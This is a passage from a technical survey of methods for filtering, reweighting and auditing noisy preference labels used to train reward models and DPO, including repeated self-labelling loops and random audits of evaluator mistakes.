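They also compared two filters on Anthropic-HH by reading 50 pairs that only GPT-4o rejected and 50 that only the vote rejected. The filters differed mostly on pairs with about equally good answers. When both answers suggested something harmful, GPT-4o still had to pick one, so it agreed with the label about half the time, while the six votes tended to split. Much of the discarded data therefore consists of near-ties and bad prompts.

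In an earlier study, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), the same group ran eight public reward models on every pair in Anthropic-HH. On 7.1 percent of the pairs, all eight gave the higher score to the response the annotator had rejected. In one of these pairs, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the annotator preferred an answer that suggests asking the dog over one that suggests a bed and toys.

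The team sampled 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of agreement between the label and the reward models. Three people relabelled them and explained their choices, and they could also answer that both answers were good or both were bad. From their notes, the team identified six sources of unreliable feedback:

| Source | Labels rejected by all eight models and by the readers | Pairs where both answers were bad | Pairs on which the readers disagreed |
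|---|---|---|---|
| Clear labelling mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question of personal taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good answer | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both answers harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both answers false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

The 64 percent is the share of clear mistakes among the labels that both the eight models and most of the readers opposed, not among all the labels that the models reject. The percentages in that column fit a total of 33 pairs, 21 of them clear mistakes, and no other total up to 40. If that total is right, the readers did not oppose the label on the other 7 of the 40 pairs. Those 7 matter most for the question of hidden evaluator mistakes, because some of them may be correct labels that all eight reward models got wrong. The six sources don't include that possibility.

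Seven out of 40 is 18 percent, close to two earlier figures. GPT-4 agreed with 16 percent of the labels that Wang and colleagues' reward models rejected most strongly. When Jones and colleagues read 20 of their classifier's most confident apparent mistakes, 3 of the labels (15 percent) were not wrong. The match may be a coincidence, since the three checks used different methods and two of the samples are tiny. Still, if about one in six strongly rejected labels is correct, and a quarter of all labels are wrong at random, then the evaluators are wrong on about 6 percent of the pairs they are confident about. In Anthropic-HH, which has roughly 161,000 training pairs, one in six of the unanimously rejected labels would be about 1,900 correct labels that the evaluators rejected.

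Yeh and colleagues flip every label that all eight models reject, which would turn each of these corrections into an error. They also suggest a more careful procedure for new data, in which annotators recheck any label that every reward model rejects. Annotators would then review the same pairs that a small-loss filter would delete.

The readers probably knew the original labels. They chose between options called "chosen is better" and "rejected is better", and in some of their notes they pointed out errors in the original label. A later version of the paper describes them as members of the same laboratory who knew the dataset well.

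### Correct labels on hard questions

Gao, Li and colleagues print nine of the pairs that Selective DPO ranked by loss, three from each of three points in the ranking. The three easiest pairs are correctly labelled, and the rejected answer in each is written in baby talk. The next three come from near the point where adding harder pairs starts to make the trained model worse. They are also correctly labelled, but the tasks include adding 62,944,725 to 438,869,736,559,012 and translating Japanese into Filipino. The rejected answer to the addition problem is about a tenth of the correct total, so the label is easy to confirm with a calculator, but a slightly stricter filter would remove the pair.

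Gao, Li and colleagues think at least two of the three hardest pairs look mislabelled. In one, the task is only to punctuate, but the answer labelled as better adds a long description of the Alaskan coast. In the other, the question is whether a sentence about paying for tickets follows from a passage that never mentions payment. A gushing paragraph about the football World Cup is labelled as better than the single word "Yes", though "Yes" may also be wrong.

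These examples suggest that the labels a model contradicts most strongly are often wrong, while correct labels on hard questions are more common near the cut-off. Nine pairs are too few to establish this, but if the pattern holds more widely, a filter that removes a small share of the pairs does much less harm than one that removes half. Gao, Li and colleagues also found that four different models learned pairs in a similar order, so a second model might well discard the same hard questions.

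Scores on GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics problems, give some idea of what the filter removed. Mistral-7B solved 30.4 percent of the problems after DPO on all of UltraFeedback, 28.6 percent after training on the easier 60 percent of the data, and 14.5 percent after training on the easier half. Gao, Li and colleagues attribute the drop to both the missing mathematics pairs and the test's strict answer format, because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test didn't accept. The three other models lost between 1 and 6 points.

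### Labels that training reverses

A filter can also reduce a label's influence without deleting it. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each label a weight that estimates the probability that it is correct. If p is the probability that the model being trained gives to the label, and η is the estimated share of the annotator's labels that are correct, the weight is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

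Training pulls the model toward the label with weight w and toward the opposite label with weight 1 − w, so a label with a weight near zero is effectively reversed.

Cao and colleagues show two such labels, with weights of 0.037 and 0.011. With η at its starting value of 0.9, these weights correspond to margins of about −5.5 and −6.7. In one pair, the prompt asks for the category number of a text about a South Korean film, and both answers begin with the correct number. The chosen answer then invents more exercises and gets several of them wrong, while the rejected one adds a single line of explanation. In the other pair, both answers identify the right phrase, but the chosen one continues with a long list of unrelated sentences.

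Both labels look wrong, and both favour the longer answer. The model is correcting a preference for length in the labels, the reverse of what happens in the tip question. So an evaluator can be less biased towards length than the labels are. But Cao and colleagues chose the two pairs to illustrate their method, so we can't tell how often a correct label gets an equally low weight. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could put high confidence in wrong labels.

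### Why careful people disagree

Labelling mistakes explained only 2 percent of the disagreements among the three readers in the study of Anthropic-HH. Nearly all the rest came from differences in taste, criteria or thresholds. In one pair, for example, a user asks which breed of dog is the smallest. In one answer the assistant says it doesn't know, and in the other it asks whether the user has a particular type of dog in mind. It is hard to say which label would be correct, but the original annotators had to choose one.

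*Diverging Preferences* found similar causes of disagreement. The researchers built a list of causes from 100 pairs in each of two datasets, all of them pairs on which annotators had disagreed. Three of the researchers then tested the list on 50 new pairs from each dataset. The causes include length, format, personal taste and the kind of user an answer seems to be written for. Annotators also disagreed about whether a model should refuse a request and about which of two refusals was better. Although preference data favours long answers on average, annotators often disagreed about how long an answer should be.

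A discarded label that favours a short answer can be hard to interpret. The annotator may have noticed an error in the long answer or may just like short answers. A developer would have to read the answers, or ask the annotators for their reasons, to find out which.

Filtering annotators instead of pairs has the same problem. Cao and colleagues estimated η for each of the 227 annotators in MultiPref from the average weight of that person's labels. Most of the estimates were close to 1, but some were much lower. They describe the annotators with low estimates as noisy, and many may be. But annotators often disagreed in this dataset, so a careful annotator with unusual but consistent taste could also get a low estimate. Removing annotators can also change the majority verdict, as Ghafouri and colleagues found with harm labels, and deciding which majority was right requires an outside standard.

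### Looking where the evaluator is sure

Some of the evaluator's mistakes aren't in the discarded data, because the annotators made them too or nobody labelled the pair. People have to check the evaluator's verdicts to find these mistakes.

Because time for human review is limited, developers often send people only the cases where the evaluator's confidence is low. In the example with 10,000 pairs, reviewers would find three quarters of the mistakes with 30 percent of the work, but they would miss all 350 high-confidence mistakes, however careful they were. The review would also give the impression that the evaluator makes mistakes only when its confidence is low.

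Researchers who study classifiers call such confident mistakes "unknown unknowns". In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost designed a game that paid people to find examples a classifier would get wrong, and paid more when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer. The players found more errors than standard testing did, and many more of the confident kind. These errors also tended to fall into coherent areas that the classifier had missed completely.

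The same game would work for a reward model. Players could write a prompt with one good and one bad answer, and earn more the further the bad answer's score exceeds the good one's. They would find only the mistakes that occur to them, and the results wouldn't show how common those mistakes are in ordinary data, because the players are looking for failures.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) made the search for confident mistakes more systematic. In its example, a classifier learned from photos of black dogs and of white and brown cats, so it labels a white dog a cat with high confidence. The paper's method first groups cases with similar features and confidence scores. A person then labels a few cases from the groups, and the method uses more of the remaining labels on groups where mistakes turn up, while still sampling some cases from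 the others.

Grouping helps a lot when mistakes cluster. Suppose the 7,000 confident pairs fall into 100 equal groups, and all 350 mistakes are in five of them, so every pair in those five is wrong. Checking one pair per group finds all five groups with 100 checks, while a random sample of 100 pairs would find about three on average. Real groups won't match the mistakes this closely, and the advantage mostly disappears if the grouping ignores the feature behind a blind spot, such as the difference in length between two answers.

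### Sending people the conflicts

Another approach is to look for disagreement between the reward model and the language model it will be used to train. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) sample several answers to each prompt from the language model. They rank the answers by how likely the language model was to write them and again by reward, then count the pairs of answers that are in the same order in both rankings. Their main experiments use eight answers per prompt, which gives 28 pairs.

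If the two rankings disagree enough, they calculate a conflict score for each answer:

conflict = |standardised reward − standardised log-probability|

"Standardised" means measured in standard deviations from the average for that prompt. If an answer's reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 0.5 standard deviations below, its conflict score is 2. Prompts with a high average conflict score go to a reviewer, and the reward model trains on the reviewer's judgments. The language model then trains against the improved reward model.

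Liu and colleagues deliberately made a weak reward model. In the safety task, they trained it on eight categories of harm and the language model on seven, with only one category in common. For comparison, they also sent the reviewer an equal number of randomly chosen answers. The table gives average scores from a stronger reward model, where lower is better for safety and higher is better for helpfulness.

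| Task and conflict threshold | No review | Random answers reviewed | Conflicting answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, loosest | 3.92 | 2.27 | 1.59 |
| Safety, strictest | 3.92 | −0.64 | −2.90 |
| Helpfulness, loosest | −2.32 | 0.22 | 2.33 |
| Helpfulness, strictest | −2.32 | 1.03 | 3.36 |

Reviewing conflicts gave better results than reviewing random answers every time. It is harder to explain why a stricter threshold, which means fewer reviews, also improved results. It did so even when the reviewed answers were chosen at random, so part of the improvement must come from something other than selecting stronger conflicts.

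The reviewers were models, not people. The reviewer in the table was a strong reward model, apparently the same one that graded the results. Using one model for both would favour any method that learns from it. The results were similar with GPT-4o as the reviewer, so this bias probably doesn't fully explain them.

The method assumes that agreement is safe. Liu and colleagues argue that if a strong language model assigns an answer a high probability and the reward model scores it highly, training on it is unlikely to introduce new harm. They discuss "shared ignorance", where neither model has enough knowledge of a subject, only as a cause of conflict. One of their examples is a request for help with secretly dumping toxic chemicals, a category of harm that neither model had been trained on. The answer gives instructions, and the reward model scores it highly, at 3.91. It counts as a conflict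 only because the language model assigned it a low probability, possibly for unrelated reasons. If that probability had been high, the two models would have agreed and nobody would have reviewed the answer.

This method might work better on the tip question than the chemicals example suggests. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its words, so longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities. A reward model that favours length will therefore often conflict with the language model, and a reviewer may see the wrong $8 answer. Other biases don't cause this conflict. If a language model tends to write in a confident tone and the reward model rewards that tone, both will score confident wrong answers highly.

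### Random audits

The simplest way to find confident mistakes is to draw pairs at random from those the evaluator is confident about and have someone judge them afresh. Because the draw doesn't depend on any model's opinion, every confident pair has the same chance of selection. If the evaluator is wrong on a share e of these pairs, the probability that an audit of n pairs contains no mistakes is

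(1 − e)^n

An audit of 100 pairs has only a 0.6 percent chance of finding no mistakes if the error rate is 5 percent, but a 37 percent chance if the error rate is 1 percent.

| Error rate among confident pairs | Pairs needed for a 95% chance of including a mistake |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are small next to the tens of thousands of pairs in a preference dataset, so cost is a poor reason to skip an audit when the error rate is likely to be 1 percent or more. But one mistake isn't enough to identify a blind spot. A developer would need to audit about 630 confident pairs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least three examples from a blind spot that covers 1 percent of them.

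If the discarded pairs contain corrections, starting with them takes much less reading than a random audit of all the confident pairs. In the example with 10,000 pairs, 315 of the 980 labels that a small-loss filter removes are corrections, so reading 8 discarded pairs gives a 95 percent chance of including one. A random audit requires reading 59 pairs for the same chance of including a mistake. However, reading the discarded pairs can't reveal mistakes that the annotators share with the evaluator, which a random audit can include.

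All of this assumes that the auditor recognises the evaluator's mistakes. If the auditor notices only one in five, an error rate of 5 percent looks like 1 percent, and the audit needs 299 pairs instead of 59 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. An auditor with the same blind spot as the evaluator will miss the mistakes that blind spot causes, however many pairs they read, and the clean result would look like evidence that the evaluator is accurate.

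Random errors by the auditor are less serious, but they add work. If the evaluator is wrong on 5 percent of pairs and the auditor is wrong on a random 10 percent, they would disagree on about 14 of every 100 pairs, and the evaluator would be wrong in only 4 or 5 of those disagreements. Someone then has to recheck each disagreement, preferably without knowing which verdict came from the evaluator.

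A calculator is enough to check the evaluator on the tip question, and tests can do the same for many programs. Questions such as whether a model should explain how to destroy an old building are harder to check. People can be cautious in the same way as the reward model, and another language model may have learned the same tendency from similar data. The best available check is probably a specialist, such as a demolition contractor, who has time to read both answers and hasn't seen the evaluator's judgment.

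## What happens when filtering is repeated over several rounds

Developers often train new evaluators on data that old ones filtered, so a mistake can pass from one evaluator to the next unless a specialist finds and corrects it. Whether the mistake becomes permanent depends mainly on whether developers reconsider discarded labels and add new ones from outside this process.

### One trip around the loop

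A typical loop has five steps:

1. A language model writes new pairs of answers, or developers reuse old ones.
2. People label some or all of the pairs.
3. The current evaluator scores the pairs and drops some of them, or writes the labels itself.
4. Developers train the next evaluator on what remains.
5. The next evaluator takes over step 3.

Only step 2 brings in new evidence about which answer is better, and many loops skip it after the first round. Step 1 adds questions without verdicts, and step 3 can only remove or overwrite verdicts. Step 4 is less clear-cut. If developers start from a better language model, it may already be able to calculate that 15 percent of $40 is $6, and training may bring out that ability.

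Suppose there are 100 labels on tip questions, 90 of them correct. The first evaluator is confidently wrong, and a small-loss filter drops 90 percent of the labels that contradict it. That leaves 9 correct labels and 10 wrong ones. An evaluator that exactly fits these 19 labels still prefers the wrong answer, but with only 53 percent confidence. The table shows the share of correct labels after a second round of filtering, under four designs.

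| Labels available in round 2 | Filter drops 90% of confident contradictions | Filter drops 90% of all contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 original labels | 90% | 47% |
| Only the 19 survivors | 47% | 8% |

In the top left cell, the mistake disappears because the second evaluator isn't confident enough for the filter to drop anything. In the bottom right cell, the mistake gets worse with every round. A first filter that dropped only 80 percent of the contradictions would have left 18 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, so the next evaluator would have been right.

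But if the first filter drops every contradiction, only the 10 wrong labels remain. Filtering all 100 labels again doesn't help in that case, because the new evaluator is as confident as the old one and drops the same 90. All of this assumes that the evaluator learns about tip questions only from tip labels.

### Confirmation bias

In pseudo-labelling, a model writes labels for unlabelled examples and then trains on them. The main danger is confirmation bias, in which training on a wrong label makes the model more confident in that label. *SemiNLL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) summarises two partial remedies that Arazo and others proposed in 2019. One blends examples during training, and the other puts a minimum number of properly labelled examples in every batch.

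Wang, Jiang and colleagues describe the same danger in filters for noisy labels, and they tested whether selecting labels more often reduces it. The existing method DivideMix sorts the whole dataset into clean and suspicious labels once per epoch, so a sorting error affects a full pass through the data. Their version sorts each batch just before training on it. On CIFAR-100, this made almost no difference when 20 or 40 percent of the labels were randomly wrong. When 80 percent were wrong, it raised accuracy from 43.3 to 58.1 percent.

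Selecting more often isn't always better, as Ji and colleagues found when they applied a network's selections at every step. Their method differs from DivideMix, which uses two networks that select data for each other, and in several other ways. These differences make it hard to say how often a filter should update in general.

Both versions of DivideMix also reuse discarded data. They keep a suspicious photo but replace its label with one the networks predict. This helps if the network just needs more examples of airplanes, but if the original label corrected a mistake the networks make, that correction is lost.

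### A verifier that never changes its mind

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, work out where such a loop ends when the evaluator stays the same. A model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on what the verifier accepted. They analyse this for linear regression, in which the model estimates a set of numbers θ. The verifier accepts an item if it lies close enough to what the verifier's own estimate, θ_c, predicts. With θ_k as the model's estimate after k rounds, they prove for a suitable version of this procedure that

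average of ‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) × average of ‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + sampling noise

where ρ is between 0 and 1. The sampling noise fades if the number of accepted items keeps growing. The model therefore ends up at the verifier's estimate, whether or not that estimate is right.

Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 1, and a model trained on a little real data starts at −3. If each round removes 30 percent of the distance to the verifier and we ignore sampling noise, the model moves like this:

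| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | −3.00 | −1.80 | −0.96 | −0.37 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Error | 3.00 | 1.80 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

The filter appears to work well for the first four rounds, so a developer who stopped testing there would expect more rounds to help, but they would make the model worse. The final model is still better than the first one because this verifier was better than the first model. If the verifier had started further from the truth than the model, the loop would eventually have left the model worse than it was at the start.

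Yi and colleagues show that a stricter verifier affects how quickly the model converges, but not where it converges. In a 60-round simulation with a biased verifier, stricter settings converged sooner. This counts against the idea that a high enough confidence threshold makes self-labelling safe.

Outside data changes where the estimate settles, provided that data bypasses the verifier. If correct outside data makes up 10 percent of the training set in every round of the example above, the estimate settles at 0.73 instead of 1. With 30 percent it settles at 0.41, and with 50 percent at 0.23. So a small share of outside data reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

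The results on images roughly follow the theory. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the outputs that a second network, the verifier, rated highest. The best model scored 21.17 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, not far from the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. With verifiers trained on less data, progress stopped early or reversed. The verifier also rejected unusual digits disproportionately often, which limited the improvement. A third experiment, on news summaries, provides no evidence about bias because its verifier compared each summary with a correct reference.

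With preference data, unlike in this theory, the evaluator usually changes from round to round, so it can improve or drift along with the model. The theory fits best when developers train one evaluator and keep using it. Afzali and colleagues present this reuse as an advantage of their small labelling model. Reuse takes few resources, but the evaluator will make the same mistakes every time.

### Reward models that train on their own labels

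In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the self-labelling loop with an evaluator that changed each round. They trained a reward model on a fraction of the human labels, used it to label the remaining pairs, and kept the labels where its confidence was at least 80 percent. They then trained the model further on the same human labels plus the new ones. They repeated this process for three rounds, relabelling all the remaining pairs each time.

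The table gives accuracy on all of RewardBench and on its trickiest conversations, where chance is 50 percent. PairRM was already a finished reward model, so it received no further human labels.

| Model and human labels used | Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 175,000 | Whole benchmark | 52.4% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
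| Gemma-2B, 175,000 | Tricky conversations | 36.0% | 37.1% | 37.1% | 35.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama3-8B, 43,750 | Whole benchmark | 68.8% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| Llama3-8B, 43,750 | Tricky conversations | 40.8% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| PairRM, none | Whole benchmark | 58.0% | 68.7% | 69.0% | 70.1% | – |
| PairRM, none | Tricky conversations | 53.3% | 43.2% | 38.4% | 43.0% | – |

The averages all rise, mostly in the first two rounds. On the tricky conversations, the three models behave differently. Llama3-8B began below chance, which suggests a systematic mistake, and self-training largely corrected it without new human labels. Gemma-2B stayed at about 36 percent, but it did little better with all the human labels, so self-training probably isn't the cause. PairRM fell from slightly above chance to well below it.

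He et al. explain that the ordinary conversations in this benchmark favour longer answers and the tricky ones favour simpler answers, and that small models struggle to satisfy both. If so, a growing preference for length could explain PairRM's decline. Yet PairRM's accuracy on safety questions rose from 39.8 to 88.9 percent over the same three rounds. The loop seems to have corrected one systematic weakness while creating another. PairRM's safety mistakes may have been mostly low-confidence, in which case the filter would have removed them, but the published accuracies don't show whether they were.

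Gemma-2B accepted about 135,000 of its own labels in the first round and 231,000 in the second. Its confidence percentages also became more accurate overall, so the extra confidence wasn't just overconfidence. But percentages that are accurate on average can still be wrong for some kinds of conversation, and the 36 percent result on tricky conversations is a good reason to suspect that here.

*PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning individual users' preferences, includes more protection against confirmation bias. It trains on human labels alone in the first iteration and gives them a fixed weight in the loss after that. It converts scores into confidence using only human-labelled comparisons, and it discards the reward model's weights before each new iteration. This prevents the new model from inheriting the old one's mistakes through its weights, but it can still learn them from the old model's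 labels. If the human-labelled comparisons include no tip questions, they can't show that the confidence is misplaced on those questions.

### Choosing again from the same labels

When every pair has an outside label, a filter can select again from the full set each round. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) does this for three rounds, combining a small-loss filter with a self-labelling one. The first round trains a language model on all the labelled pairs. Each later round uses the model's probabilities to calculate a margin for every original pair, keeps the 70 percent with the highest signed margins, and adds new pairs that the model has written and labelled.

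Pairs dropped in one round can return in the next, but few do. Ko and colleagues measured the overlap between the sets kept in successive rounds as the number of pairs in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged about 0.90, compared with 0.54 for random selection. Since 70 percent of the pairs were kept each time, an overlap of 0.90 means that about one in eight dropped pairs returned in the next round. For the largest model, Mistral-7B, about one in 28 returned.

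Different models also dropped many of the same pairs. Their overlap was at least 0.83, which means any two models agreed on at least 78 percent of the pairs to drop. The models may have agreed because the labels on these pairs are bad or because the models share mistakes, and we can't tell which from the overlap.

The results are evidence against the simplest worry about repeated filtering, that each round strengthens the best-known shared bias, a preference for longer answers. On UltraFeedback, the trained model's scores followed answer length least when Ko and colleagues selected pairs by margin, and followed GPT-4's ratings as closely as they did without selection. One reason may be that the first round used every label, so the model had already learned from the pairs it later dropped.

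The original labels also seem to matter. When the total number of pairs was held constant, the loop worked best with 30 to 70 percent of the pairs coming from the model, and worse when all of them did. With 70 percent of the original pairs kept, adding more of the model's own pairs helped until there were twice as many as in the whole original dataset, but performance dropped slightly at three times as many. Ko and colleagues suggest that the model's bias or a lack of variety might be the cause. The only wrong labels they tested were ones reversed at random, and three rounds may be too few to show a slow drift.

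### What a small clean set can do

In *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024) start the loop from a few labels known to be right. Their method uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a text:

1. Train a helper model on the clean pairs.
2. For every noisy pair, subtract the log-perplexity of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. A high result means that the helper finds the chosen answer less likely, so the label is suspicious.
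3. Take the pairs with the most extreme results. Accept the least suspicious labels and reverse the most suspicious ones.
4. Train the helper on these as well as the clean pairs, and repeat with a larger share of the data each time.
5. Choose a cut-off and reverse all the labels that look more suspicious than that.

Before step 1, the helper couldn't separate right labels from wrong ones at all. When 40 percent of the labels in a set of 12,066 pairs were reversed at random, ordinary DPO reached 53.2 percent accuracy. The loop reached 81.4 percent when it started from 10 clean pairs, 94.2 percent with 30, 95.4 percent with 50 and 96.0 percent with 200. The repeated rounds spread what is learned from the clean pairs, so the result depends on those pairs.

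Random errors are easier to handle than a blind spot, because almost any clean pairs show the general direction, while a blind spot requires clean pairs that fall within it. If tip questions make up 1 percent of the data, 10 randomly chosen clean pairs have a 10 percent chance of including at least one, 50 have a 39 percent chance and 200 have an 87 percent chance. If the clean set includes none and the helper prefers the long answer, the loop will reverse the correct labels with high confidence.

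Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, try to do without a clean set. A small network gives each labelled pair a weight between 0 and 1. To train this network, they translate prompts into Chinese and back, which rewords them slightly. The model being trained should give the same verdict on a pair before and after the translation, and only verdicts above a confidence threshold count.

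Their measurements show why this kind of check can miss confident mistakes. They counted how often the verdicts of a model trained on the original labels contradicted those labels, and how often its verdicts changed after translation. Even if every verdict that changed was wrong, most of the wrong verdicts stayed the same. The last column gives the smallest share of wrong verdicts that could have stayed the same.

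| Dataset | Threshold | Pairs kept | Verdicts against the original label | Verdicts changed by translation | Contradictions that survive translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.55 | 85.3% | 20.0% | 8.9% | At least 55% |
| Summaries | 0.60 | 70.9% | 17.3% | 5.9% | At least 66% |
| Summaries | 0.70 | 45.2% | 11.9% | 2.2% | At least 82% |
| Dialogues | 0.55 | 76.7% | 28.5% | 5.4% | At least 81% |
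| Dialogues | 0.60 | 56.3% | 24.4% | 2.8% | At least 89% |
| Dialogues | 0.70 | 27.7% | 16.4% | 1.5% | At least 91% |

A stricter threshold leaves fewer mistakes, but rewording exposes a smaller fraction of those that remain. The dialogues come from Anthropic's public data, which contains many doubtful labels, so the model is probably right in some of the cases where it contradicts the label. The expansion conditions from self-training theory explain the rest quite well, since rewording a tip question doesn't change its subject.

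Giving labels a low weight does less damage than deleting them. When 20 percent of the summary labels were wrong, the network gave wrong labels an average weight of 0.33 and correct ones 0.72. If corrections made up 90 percent of the labels on tip questions and got a bit less than half the weight of the labels that repeat the mistake, they would count as about 81 percent, and the next model would still learn the right answer. With 40 percent of the dialogue labels reversed, wrong labels got an average weight of 0.50 and correct ones 0.52, so the weights barely separated the two.

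Qu and colleagues also compared their method with a version that trains the weighting network on 256 or 512 checked pairs. The checked pairs gave a lower win rate against ordinary DPO in four of six settings. This need not contradict Kong and colleagues' results, because the two methods use clean labels for different purposes. Kong and colleagues' helper first learns about preferences from the clean pairs, whereas Qu and colleagues' model trains on a large dataset in which most labels are right. Qu and colleagues' checking was also lighter, because language models did it and changed a label only when three of them agreed that it was wrong. Qu and colleagues suspect that a small clean set may not represent the whole dataset.

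### Handing the labels to a stronger model

Replacing the model being trained can also bring knowledge into a loop. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels, and it may contain knowledge that the weaker model lacks. Burns and others proposed this method in 2023 to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves.

Filtering the weak labels can help. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) asks the weak model each question several times and discards questions on which its answers vary too much. Consistent answers were more often correct, and the strong model learned more from them. But where the weak model is systematically wrong, it gives the same wrong answer each time, and the filter keeps that answer.

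When Shi and colleagues raised the threshold on the weak model's certainty, the questions left for the strong model became easier, with average difficulty falling from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Counting and probability questions dropped from 10.8 to 4.3 percent of the data. If two more rounds of filtering each reduced their share by the same proportion, these questions would make up less than 1 percent.

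Developers can keep the hard questions whose labels were filtered out and label them again once a better model is available. Whether the new labels add information depends on what the labelling model has learned. A student that has learned to solve probability problems can supply labels that its supervisor couldn't. But if the student has picked up the supervisor's preference for long answers, its labels will repeat that preference on the questions that the first filter removed.

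There isn't much evidence here on whether strong students correct a supervisor's systematic errors, because the overall scores combine these with random errors, which a student can ignore much more easily. Afzali and colleagues' comparison with human labels is also harder to interpret because the weak model's mistakes affect two stages of training. The strong model learns to imitate the chosen answers before preference training, and in the weak-label runs the weak model picks those answers too. The reported win rates compare the trained model with its starting point, so if each run uses its own starting point, a worse one makes the improvement look larger.

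### Which pairs should go back to people

Annotators can't recheck everything in a large pipeline, so these pipelines are designed to get more use out of each human label. In Skywork-Reward-V2's pipeline, for example, the second opinions draw on similar human-labelled pairs. This could keep a correction on a tip question from being filtered out, as long as people have labelled some tip questions and filtering hasn't removed those labels.

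Repeated rounds also make it possible to find some evaluator mistakes by comparing evaluators, which a single round doesn't allow. If developers archive the discarded pairs with their original labels, each new evaluator can score them again. If the second evaluator agrees with a label that the first one rejected, even though it never trained on that pair, one of the two evaluators must be wrong, and the original annotator may have been right. At the rate implied by Ko and colleagues' overlap of 0.90, if a filter drops 3,000 of 10,000 pairs, about 370 of them would return in the next round, which is few enough for people to read. Mistakes that both evaluators make won't appear on that list, so some of the human labeling should still go to randomly chosen pairs, and those labels should not be filtered.
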